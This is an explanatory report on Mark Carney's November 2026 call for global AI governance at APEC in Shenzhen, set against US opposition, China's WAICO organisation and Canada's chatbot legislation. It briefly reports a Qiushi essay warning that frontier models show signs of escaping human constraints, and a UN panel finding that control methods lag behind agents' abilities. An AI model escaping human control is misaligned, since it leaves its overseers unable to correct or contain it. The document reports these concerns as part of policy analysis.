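# Mark Carney's call for global AI governance at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

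## The speaker, the summit and what global AI governance means

On 18 November 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, told reporters in Shenzhen, China, that the absence of global governance for artificial intelligence (AI) was "an enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop frameworks for it. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) credits both quotations to the Guardian. Carney was attending the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies, and had discussed AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before. He named economic, biological and democratic dangers and a threat to human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026). The day after Carney's remarks, the American president, Donald Trump, told the summit that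 the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Mark Carney

Carney, an economist, became prime minister in March 2025 without ever having held elected office. He was governor of the Bank of Canada from 2008 to 2013 and of the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020, the first foreigner to hold that post. He also chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The Group of 20 large economies (G20) had set up the board in 2009, after the banking crisis, so that national regulators could agree on common rules for finance. The board relies on its members to put its recommendations into their own law and cannot compel those that fail to do so.

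Carney has spent years in a form of international governance that works without a treaty or a court. The parallel with AI is limited, because few countries have an authority with the kind of power over AI developers that financial supervisors have over banks. When the board began its work, nearly every member already had a central bank or supervisor with the legal power to inspect a bank's books.

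### APEC

Twelve governments, including Canada and the United States, founded APEC in 1989 to promote trade and investment across the Pacific. China joined in 1991 together with Hong Kong and Taiwan, which is why APEC calls its members "economies" rather than countries. Its members account for 62% of the world's GDP and 48% of its trade, according to *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), by the Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding. But APEC has little power, and Dawn's *Chinese president pushes for global body to govern AI* (2025) accurately calls it a consultative forum.

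APEC decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. At the 2018 summit in Papua New Guinea, the leaders failed for the first time to issue a joint declaration, because the American and Chinese delegations could not agree on its language about trade. The texts that APEC adopts are not legally binding, and members carry out their promises voluntarily. Even so, most members kept a 2012 promise to cut tariffs on 54 environmental goods, such as solar panels and wind turbines, to 5% or less by the end of 2015. Tariffs are published, so any exporter can check them, but few promises about AI are as easy to verify.

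The host changes every year and has a large say in the agenda. South Korea hosted in 2025, when the leaders endorsed an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which TechInformed describes as support for the region's AI capacity. China hosted in 2026, and Vietnam is due to host in 2027. Officials negotiate most of the wording before the leaders meet. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen meeting opened, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the officials' talks, said that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). As the host's representative, Chen had an interest in reporting agreement.

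The United States and China both belong to APEC because it began as a trade forum when each wanted access to the other's market, and because membership places no legal limits on either. Few other international groups include both countries. The G7 group of rich democracies leaves out China, and the BRICS group of emerging powers leaves out the United States. Turobov and colleagues credit APEC with using trade rules to maintain communication between the two. For AI, having both countries as members matters more than the size of the membership, since most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) comes from American and Chinese companies. But India, Britain and nearly all of Europe are outside APEC, so an agreement there could cover most of the leading developers and still be far from global.

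### Four things the phrase can mean

Global AI governance means rules, standards and institutions for AI that countries agree on, whether binding or voluntary. It includes shared principles, technical standards, information exchange, and binding limits with some means of verification. A government can support some of these and reject others.

Shared principles are statements of what governments hope AI will do and what they hope to avoid. In September 2024 the member states of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, which, as United Nations in China summarises it, commits them to using AI for sustainable development while managing its risks. Turobov and colleagues collected 327 documents on AI that APEC, the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued between 2015 and 2024, and found that all four bodies shared the same ten priorities,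 from education and work to climate policy. Governments can agree on principles easily because each government decides for itself whether it is keeping to them.

A technical standard is more exact, describing a procedure or measurement closely enough for an outsider to check whether a company has followed it. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for them, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. Companies anywhere can pay an auditor to certify them. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A certificate is evidence about a company's management, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe. Standards for testing models are much less settled. In a speech in Shanghai that the United Nations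 transcribed, the speaker was still asking for "common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility".

Exchange of information means that governments tell each other what they have learned, for instance about accidents or what new models can do. Both starting points Carney suggested in Shenzhen, ways to monitor AI and a habit of sharing lessons from incidents, are of this kind. Worldwide, such exchange is patchy. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had put forward institutions to join a UN-backed global network whose members are to help each other build AI capacity, meaning skills and computing power, according to UN News (2026). Those countries make up about a tenth of the UN's membership, and the network focuses on capacity, while Carney was concerned with hazards.

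Many people take governance to mean binding limits on states, with inspectors who can find out whether states have broken them. Nuclear materials have such a system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI has no worldwide equivalent. The nearest thing is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses in 27 countries and lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a real limit, but the two leaders only affirmed it in a meeting, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it.

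Verification would be hard because a finished AI model is a set of files. Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity, all of which outsiders can count or see. But anyone who obtains the finished files can copy them in hours and run them on far less equipment, so an inspector who arrives after training may find nothing to inspect.

These distinctions explain some of the confusion around the Shenzhen summit. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to EconoTimes. Taken literally, this would rule out even a shared list of accidents. In Shenzhen, Trump objected more narrowly to regulation, and a government could share that objection and still exchange information with others.

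### The case for international rules

The argument that national law is not enough starts from how AI spreads between countries. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it over the internet in a hundred others. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people everywhere can download and alter their own copies, and the company cannot recall them. A Canadian court can fine a firm that does business in Canada, but it has no power over a file on a server abroad. The speaker in Shanghai concluded that "systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders", and in the same speech praised China's policy of releasing models openly, which is one of the main reasons AI systems cross borders so easily.

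AI's harms can also cross borders, some more easily than others. If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, the disease would spread beyond the country whose lax rules allowed it, and a failure in one large financial market spreads to others within hours. Countries clearly need each other's cooperation against these two dangers on Carney's list. The need is less clear for threats to human dignity. When an employer or a police force uses AI to treat people badly, the victims usually live under the same law as the culprit, and their own parliament can act. Threats to democracy fall in between, because either a foreign government or a domestic party may run a disinformation campaign.

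Countries also fear losing ground. A country that restrains its own developers alone bears the loss of business and perhaps of military advantage, while every country shares the gain in safety. If others carry on, there may be hardly any gain. How much governance is needed depends on what each side prefers. If two countries would each rather race ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back, they face what game theory calls the prisoner's dilemma. A promise will not solve it, because each has a reason to break its word, so they need inspections and penalties. If each would hold back as long as the other did, the obstacle is mistrust, and reliable information about what the other side is doing might be enough.

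Outsiders can't easily tell which situation the United States and China are in. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 23 October 2026 that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. A government would say that whether it sincerely wanted mutual restraint or hoped to slow a competitor down.

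Poorer countries have a separate reason to want international rules, which is more about fairness than safety. Guterres said in July that a third of humanity is still offline, while computing power, expertise and investment are concentrated in a few countries and companies. A Fudan University report warns that without cooperation, developing countries may remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters" for a long time. Some kind of rules will reach them anyway through the products they buy, and international talks at least offer them a chance to help write those rules.

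### The case against

Opponents' first objection is that treaties take too long. Diplomats worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect only in 1997. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the computing power used to train advanced AI had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, or doubled roughly every five months. A treaty that took as long would be regulating machines its drafters had never seen. Even a single legislature has trouble keeping up. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill designed for something else. *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, also starts from the premise that AI is moving faster than international rules. Supporters of global governance take this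 as a reason to hurry, while opponents take it as a reason to expect failure.

A deeper worry is who would write the rules. An international body gives each member a chance to shape them to its own advantage, and a country that is behind gains from any rule that holds back the country in front. An open society's companies would probably have to comply, with journalists and courts watching, while a closed society could sign the rules and secretly ignore them. China has proposed a world AI organisation and has considered Shanghai for its headquarters. When Xi promoted the plan at the 2025 summit, Dawn described him as also positioning China as an alternative to the United States on trade, and an American official could reasonably see the two efforts as connected. Large companies can also capture rules, and licences and audits that a rich developer can easily afford may put a small one out of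 business.

Rules can also come too early. Nobody yet knows which of the feared harms will be serious, or which tests predict them, and a mistake in a treaty is much harder to fix than one in a statute because every party must agree to the correction. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even Guterres, who favours international governance, expects AI to speed up medical breakthroughs. If he is right, when a rule delays a useful system for two years, people will die whom the system could have saved, and incident reports won't record those deaths.

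Some sceptics of a single rulebook still favour cooperation. Turobov and colleagues argue that countries can reach similar results by different routes, which they call functional equivalence. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union has committed itself to data sets that represent African populations. On this view, the world needs systems that can work alongside each other, and waiting for one law wastes time. Turobov and colleagues draw on declarations, strategies and press releases, which were sorted by theme with the help of a language model and then checked by hand. These documents are good evidence of what the organisations say they want, but they cannot show that any algorithm became less biased. The argument also suits some problems better than others. If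 a country chooses a poor method against biased lending, its own borrowers suffer and its neighbours may learn from the mistake, whereas with engineered diseases the least careful country sets the level of risk for everyone.

Most of these objections apply most strongly to binding limits. A scheme for sharing accident reports could start within months and change its form every year, and it would give a rival little power over anyone's industry. But secrecy would hinder it, because an honest report of how an AI system failed may reveal how the system works or that an army was using it, and companies and defence ministries are reluctant to disclose such information.

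## The dispute over global AI rules, October 2025 to November 2026

### Gyeongju: a Chinese proposal and an empty American chair

APEC's leaders met in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 31 October and 1 November 2025. Trump met Xi just beforehand, then flew home and missed the leaders' session, where Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to set rules for AI and promote joint work on it. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had launched the idea in Shanghai in July, but Xi had not spoken about it before, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Xi wanted AI to become a "public good for the international community".

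The United States kept most of its influence over the summit's text despite Trump's absence. The leaders' declaration left out both multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, which the previous year's had mentioned, and analysts told Reuters that the omission reflected Washington's views. Heo Yoon, a trade economist at Sogang University in Seoul, said that few countries believed in a new trade order without the United States. The leaders also endorsed the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. The American delegation could have blocked it, so it must have found the programme acceptable, but it would hardly have accepted a Chinese-led organisation with power over rules.

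The meeting between Trump and Xi led more immediately to a one-year deal to roll back some of the trade and technology controls their countries had imposed on each other. The two governments could evidently bargain directly over technology while disagreeing about who should govern it.

### The American refusal in New Delhi

Kratsios rejected global governance of AI on 20 February 2026, the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a small meeting about AI's dangers. India's summit admitted 300,000 people, and the American think tank Brookings, in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), found it more like a trade show than a policy conference. Kratsios led the American delegation and was also there as a salesman.

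He gave several reasons, recorded in the White House transcript, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI rules should serve the needs of particular people and therefore have to be local. He said bureaucracy and central control would slow the adoption of AI, on which its benefits depend. He accused international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades. In his view, worry about risk gives officials an excuse to centralise power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He said it also protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He told governments that the international efforts on offer were either purely symbolic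 or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

The objection about tyranny is a serious one. Any government that wanted to censor its critics would want control of a world body that could decide who may run which model, and democracies could not be sure of controlling it themselves. But like most objections to global rules, this one applies to binding powers and hardly at all to the exchange of information. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker. Reactor building in the West stalled mainly because of cost, national licensing and public alarm after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and international inspectors had little to do with it. People who want AI to avoid a similar stall therefore have a reason to care about preventing accidents.

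Kratsios also left out the many international bodies that do practical work without threatening countries' independence. Governments agree on rules for air traffic and post because international flights and mail depend on them, and the United States takes part in both systems.

He objected to foreign or international bodies writing AI rules, but not to regulation itself. He told the summit that the public would trust AI only if frameworks protected its interests, and he favoured adapting existing law into rules for particular uses and industries. The administration was working with legislators on a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, among other things.

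He urged other governments to seek "sovereign AI", meaning the best available technology run on their own soil and under their own laws. He said the best available technology was American. More than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms were already outside the United States. To win more customers, he announced finance from several American agencies, a scheme to fit foreign companies' products into American systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer service, to help install them. International rules could hinder those sales, which gives him a motive for his arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

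American practice was milder than the speech. The United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the rest of the G7 and dozens of other countries, although it had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. Brookings took the signature as a sign that Washington might accept non-binding cooperation while opposing new institutions. The signature is weak evidence for that because the declaration is voluntary. Better evidence is that the American government's AI testing centre, which the administration had renamed but kept, still convened an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

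### Évian: who may use American models

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the American government restricted two frontier models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that Trump had told the company to block foreigners from using its advanced models, on grounds of national security. Anthropic had built one of the two, Mythos, to find flaws in software so that defenders could repair them, but security experts feared it would help attackers just as much. Raphaël Bitter of the G7 Research Group in Toronto writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) that Anthropic was ordered to suspend the models and shut them down worldwide without notice.

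In February, Kratsios had promised foreign buyers that they would control the American technology they bought. Four months later, a single national order changed what people in every other country could use, and their governments had no say. The episode is a better argument for some form of international governance than most made at summits. It also gave other countries a reason to build their own technology or buy it elsewhere.

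G7 leaders therefore spent part of their time discussing a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the restricted models, partly to strengthen their own cyber defences. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined a working session on the last day, along with executives from other G7 countries.

The G7 leaders made modest commitments on paper. In *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber experts group to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate". Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. Bitter adds that the leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations and to develop common ways of assessing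 models. None of these commitments is binding, because the G7 has no treaty and no means of enforcing them.

The AI topics discussed at Évian already included sharing information about incidents, which Carney would later suggest in Shenzhen. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists this topic beside supply chains and infrastructure. It also notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary framework under which AI developers report on how they manage risks, even though G7 officials had updated it in May.

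### Geneva: everyone at one table

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly resolution that set up the dialogue also created a Scientific Panel of 40 experts to supply it with evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which presented its first report at the meeting.

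The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two countries could therefore cover about 90% of that capacity, which an agreement among the other 191 countries would not reach.

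The co-chairs made no recommendations because they feared governments would treat the panel as a political actor. This protects the panel's credibility but leaves governments free to welcome the findings and do nothing. The dialogue produced no binding rule, and its main firm outcome is a second session, set for New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has so far provided for no later sessions, while the panel's mandate runs for three years.

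The United States attended the forum that Kratsios had singled out in February, but sent an adviser from his office, Katie Strickland. She spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

The preparations showed a different division. In more than 1,500 written submissions received over six months, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of those governments worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. China's offer in Shanghai ten days later was aimed at them.

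### Shanghai: Xi's case

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the first time he had attended the annual event in person. In his speech, released by Xinhua as *Full text* (2026), he asked countries to keep AI open and under human control, respect different cultures and give the UN an important role in governing AI. He wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also attacked the overstretching of national security in AI, an obvious reference to American controls on chips.

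He made concrete promises to developing countries. Over five years China would offer them 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, and it would give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. It would also open centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS. Other governments cannot enforce these pledges, but they are more specific than anything the G7 offered poorer countries at Évian.

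On safety, Xi called for monitoring, early warning, emergency response and measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger of AI in particular. But Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including the Communist Party's political control and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati found no clear sign that China's leaders shared AI safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue aims of their own.

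In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more hopeful about the change. She argued that when Chinese models were well behind, officials in Beijing could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as somebody else's problem. Now that Chinese models were approaching the frontier, a government that wanted to lead had to address those dangers. Lu left open whether action would follow, and noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

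### Chengdu: what 21 economies could agree on

The APEC ministers responsible for digital policy met in Chengdu, in south-western China, on 23 July. Their statement is relevant to the Shenzhen summit because the same 21 members had to agree to every line. In the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers encouraged members to expand connectivity, teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it and support open-source projects with strong security. They described sharing knowledge and technology as voluntary and "on mutually acceptable terms", and acknowledged that members had "different approaches" to AI policy.

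The ministers named data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI as risks. They expressed "deep concern" only about scams, which harm people in every member economy and which no government defends. Their statement does not mention engineered diseases, systems that escape human control or accidents with frontier models. The part closest to Carney's later proposal is a call for members to exchange information and good practice on the named risks.

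The next day, officials at an APEC forum on AI issued a second statement, also published by APEC (2026). It covers secure development, responsible adoption, innovation and wider participation, and like the first, it only encourages members to act. Its one organisational commitment is to discuss AI policy at meetings of APEC's existing digital economy group. This small step gave members a regular place to talk about AI without creating a new institution and asking the United States to join it.

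### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A week before the Chengdu meeting, China had founded its own institution, WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on 16 July, and Guterres attended. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance in AI and to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not part of the UN.

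WAICO's Council, made up of its members, makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international bodies as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI products with those that supply them, and supporting the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, puts technical standards first, along with compatibility between systems and support for open-source software.

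None of these published functions would let WAICO inspect an AI developer or punish a state. Despite the ambition Xi had announced in Gyeongju, it is designed more like a development agency with a standards office than a regulator. This undercuts the American fear of a world bureaucracy, at least for now, but it also means WAICO would do little about the dangers Xi raised in Shanghai.

Eight more countries signed within weeks. Seven of them, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, joined on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. SESEC lists 37 members that summer: 16 in Asia, counting Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any G7 country. A Chinese centre estimated that the members had nearly half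 the world's land and population, though China alone accounts for more than a third of that population.

By November WAICO had 38 founding members, at least six of which also belonged to APEC: China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions, approved the agreement. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun noted that China was the first country to ratify it. Ratification binds a state to a treaty, while a signature usually signals only that the state intends to join. Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that Guo also said China was still working to bring the organisation into full operation. When Carney arrived in Shenzhen, WAICO had a treaty and a host city but had hardly begun to work.

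Supporters focus on representation. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), complained that developing countries had far too little voice in a fragmented system and praised China for ratifying in under four months. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, by a Fudan team led by Yao (2026), presented WAICO as a platform for the global South and argued that cooperation should leave poorer countries able to build AI for themselves. Both sources come from within the Chinese system, but the complaint is fair. Most countries had no seat at Évian, and the order to Anthropic had just shown how little they could rely on access to American models.

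Critics suspect that China wants customers and followers more than partners. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in DigiChina's collection, called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. If officials train on Chinese models and their ministries adopt standards written around those models, switching suppliers later becomes expensive. She added that China's earlier organisations for governing technology had not done particularly well, but that this offer was more attractive than most. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would put its promises of equality and diversity above its political preferences. Her example was Taiwan, which is developing a language model on its own data to avoid depending on China. China would be unlikely to support that project, even though Xi often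 speaks of respect for other cultures.

Speakers at a closed discussion that Brookings helped to run on 23 July, whom Tanner and colleagues do not name, were harsher. They called WAICO more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The remark about Africa seems inconsistent with the membership list, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African, but the criticism about commitments is sounder. Some participants thought Chinese companies had already done more for poorer countries by giving models away than the government had through diplomacy.

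The United States was also gathering partners. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, had grown to 24 signatories by the end of June, including Germany and the European Union. Its founding declaration is not binding either. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, a sensible choice for a country between two large suppliers. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups together would make every question about AI look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they could keep using American models.

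### Copying, chips and a warning in Qiushi

Trust between the two governments declined further in the autumn. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Kratsios had hinted at the charge in New Delhi, when he claimed that American companies could recognise their own innovations in rivals' breakthroughs.

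Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice during talks with the Americans in July. An unnamed American official told the agency that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people who knew the Chinese developers' work considered it one cause among several. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models, Washington has less need of an agreement, because it can hope to keep its lead by closing off access. If they would have caught up anyway, closing off access would delay them only a little. Either way, the dispute makes each side wary of exchanging technical details about how its models behave, even for the sake of safety.

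Chips caused a similar argument. American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent such chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies that rent out these chips that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring rented computing under export controls more generally. American officials see such limits as closing a loophole, while Beijing sees them as another example of the overstretching of national security that Xi had complained about in Shanghai.

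China then proposed its own export controls. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. Exporters of open-source models would get simpler licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. In July Arcesati had wondered whether talk of such controls reflected real concern about unsafe AI or a fear of losing know-how, and the draft fits both explanations. It also partly conflicts with the openness Xi had promised developing countries, although the exemptions preserve much of that openness.

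Yet China's public language about the dangers became much stronger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal had published another essay on human control in July, the day before Xi's speech, but Arcesati said it leaned towards the broader idea that people should keep their judgement and power in an age of AI. The November essay was much closer to what Western safety researchers fear.

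Together with Wang Yi's call in October for talks on common rules, the essay suggested that China was ready at least to discuss loss of control. The party does not use its theory journal for casual speculation, and officials who read such a warning there can raise the subject more safely with foreigners. But the essay does not bind the Chinese government, and it may have been written partly to slow a competitor. The Americans had also kept a channel open. Trump had made a state visit to Beijing in May, and by July the two governments were working out the form of a regular dialogue on AI.

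Participants in the Brookings discussion had expected little from the UN unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific issue, and they suggested incidents involving openly published models or reports of risks to the financial system. Both issues are too narrow to settle who governs AI. On 17 November, the day Carney met Xi, Chen Xu announced a consensus on AI but gave no details, Stan (2026) reported in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*.

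## Canada's AI policy and its reopening to China before the summit

When Carney arrived in Shenzhen, Canada had a national AI strategy, a small safety institute and a chatbot bill that Parliament had not yet passed, but no general AI law. His government had resumed working relations with Beijing about a year earlier, mainly because both sides wanted to undo tariffs on cars, canola and seafood.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

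Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, had tried to regulate AI with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which his government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It would also have created a national form of incident reporting by requiring the company responsible for such a system to notify a minister if it caused material harm or was likely to.

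Bill C-27 left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics objected that the government was asking MPs to approve a law without knowing whom it covered. ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill, and ministers then had to propose amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. That left a voluntary 2023 code for developers of generative AI, which carried no penalties.

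### A first year spent on adoption

Carney's government showed little interest in reviving AIDA. In May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's first minister for AI, and within weeks Solomon said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation. In June Carney chaired the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, where the leaders' statement on AI was mostly about prosperity, with little about the technology's dangers. The leaders promised to help small companies adopt AI and to hold a competition to find uses for it in government.

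Solomon had promised a national AI strategy by the end of 2025 and missed the date by five months. Critics said the government's advisory group leaned too far towards industry. By May 2026 public debate had moved on to safety and social effects, according to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*.

The main federal body for studying those dangers was the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It conducted and funded research, helped test models and belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, but it had no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Its funding averaged C$10 million a year, while a frontier developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one system.

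### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account at least seven months earlier over troubling posts, some of which described gun violence scenarios. The company told the police only after the killings, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the killings.

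Solomon met OpenAI's representatives to ask when the company refers a user to the police. Federal ministers then threatened to legislate unless it changed its practice, Osman reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*. Ministers had already confirmed in January, before the shooting, that they were preparing an online safety bill, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. Earlier versions of that bill had dealt mainly with social media. The Logic reported that ministers began to talk publicly about regulating chatbots after they learned what OpenAI had known, so the shooting probably changed the scope of federal policy.

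OpenAI said in an open letter that, under its recently changed rules, it would now report conversations like the killer's. It also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the company had not yet produced a plan for doing this, and argued that only enforceable duties would ensure that promises were kept.

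A legal duty to report would have drawbacks, though. A company that faced a fine for missing a killer would have reason to read more private conversations and report anything doubtful to the police, who would then visit people who had written a violent story or vented their anger. Many people who confide in a chatbot about violent thoughts will never act on them, and some might stop seeking help if they expected the police to find out. A duty limited to threats that a trained person has judged credible would reduce these problems but miss some cases.

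Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June. It would bar under-16s from holding social media accounts, except on platforms that earn an exemption by protecting children well enough. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) reported that Miller left chatbots out of the age limit because they can be useful in schools. The bill would instead require chatbot operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, poses as a human being or a doctor, or manipulates people into emotional dependence.

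Under Bill C-34, if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill or seriously injure someone else, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The law firm DLA Piper says in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) that this requirement is almost certainly a direct response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A new Digital Safety Commission could fine operators up to C$10 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose larger fines for the worst offences.

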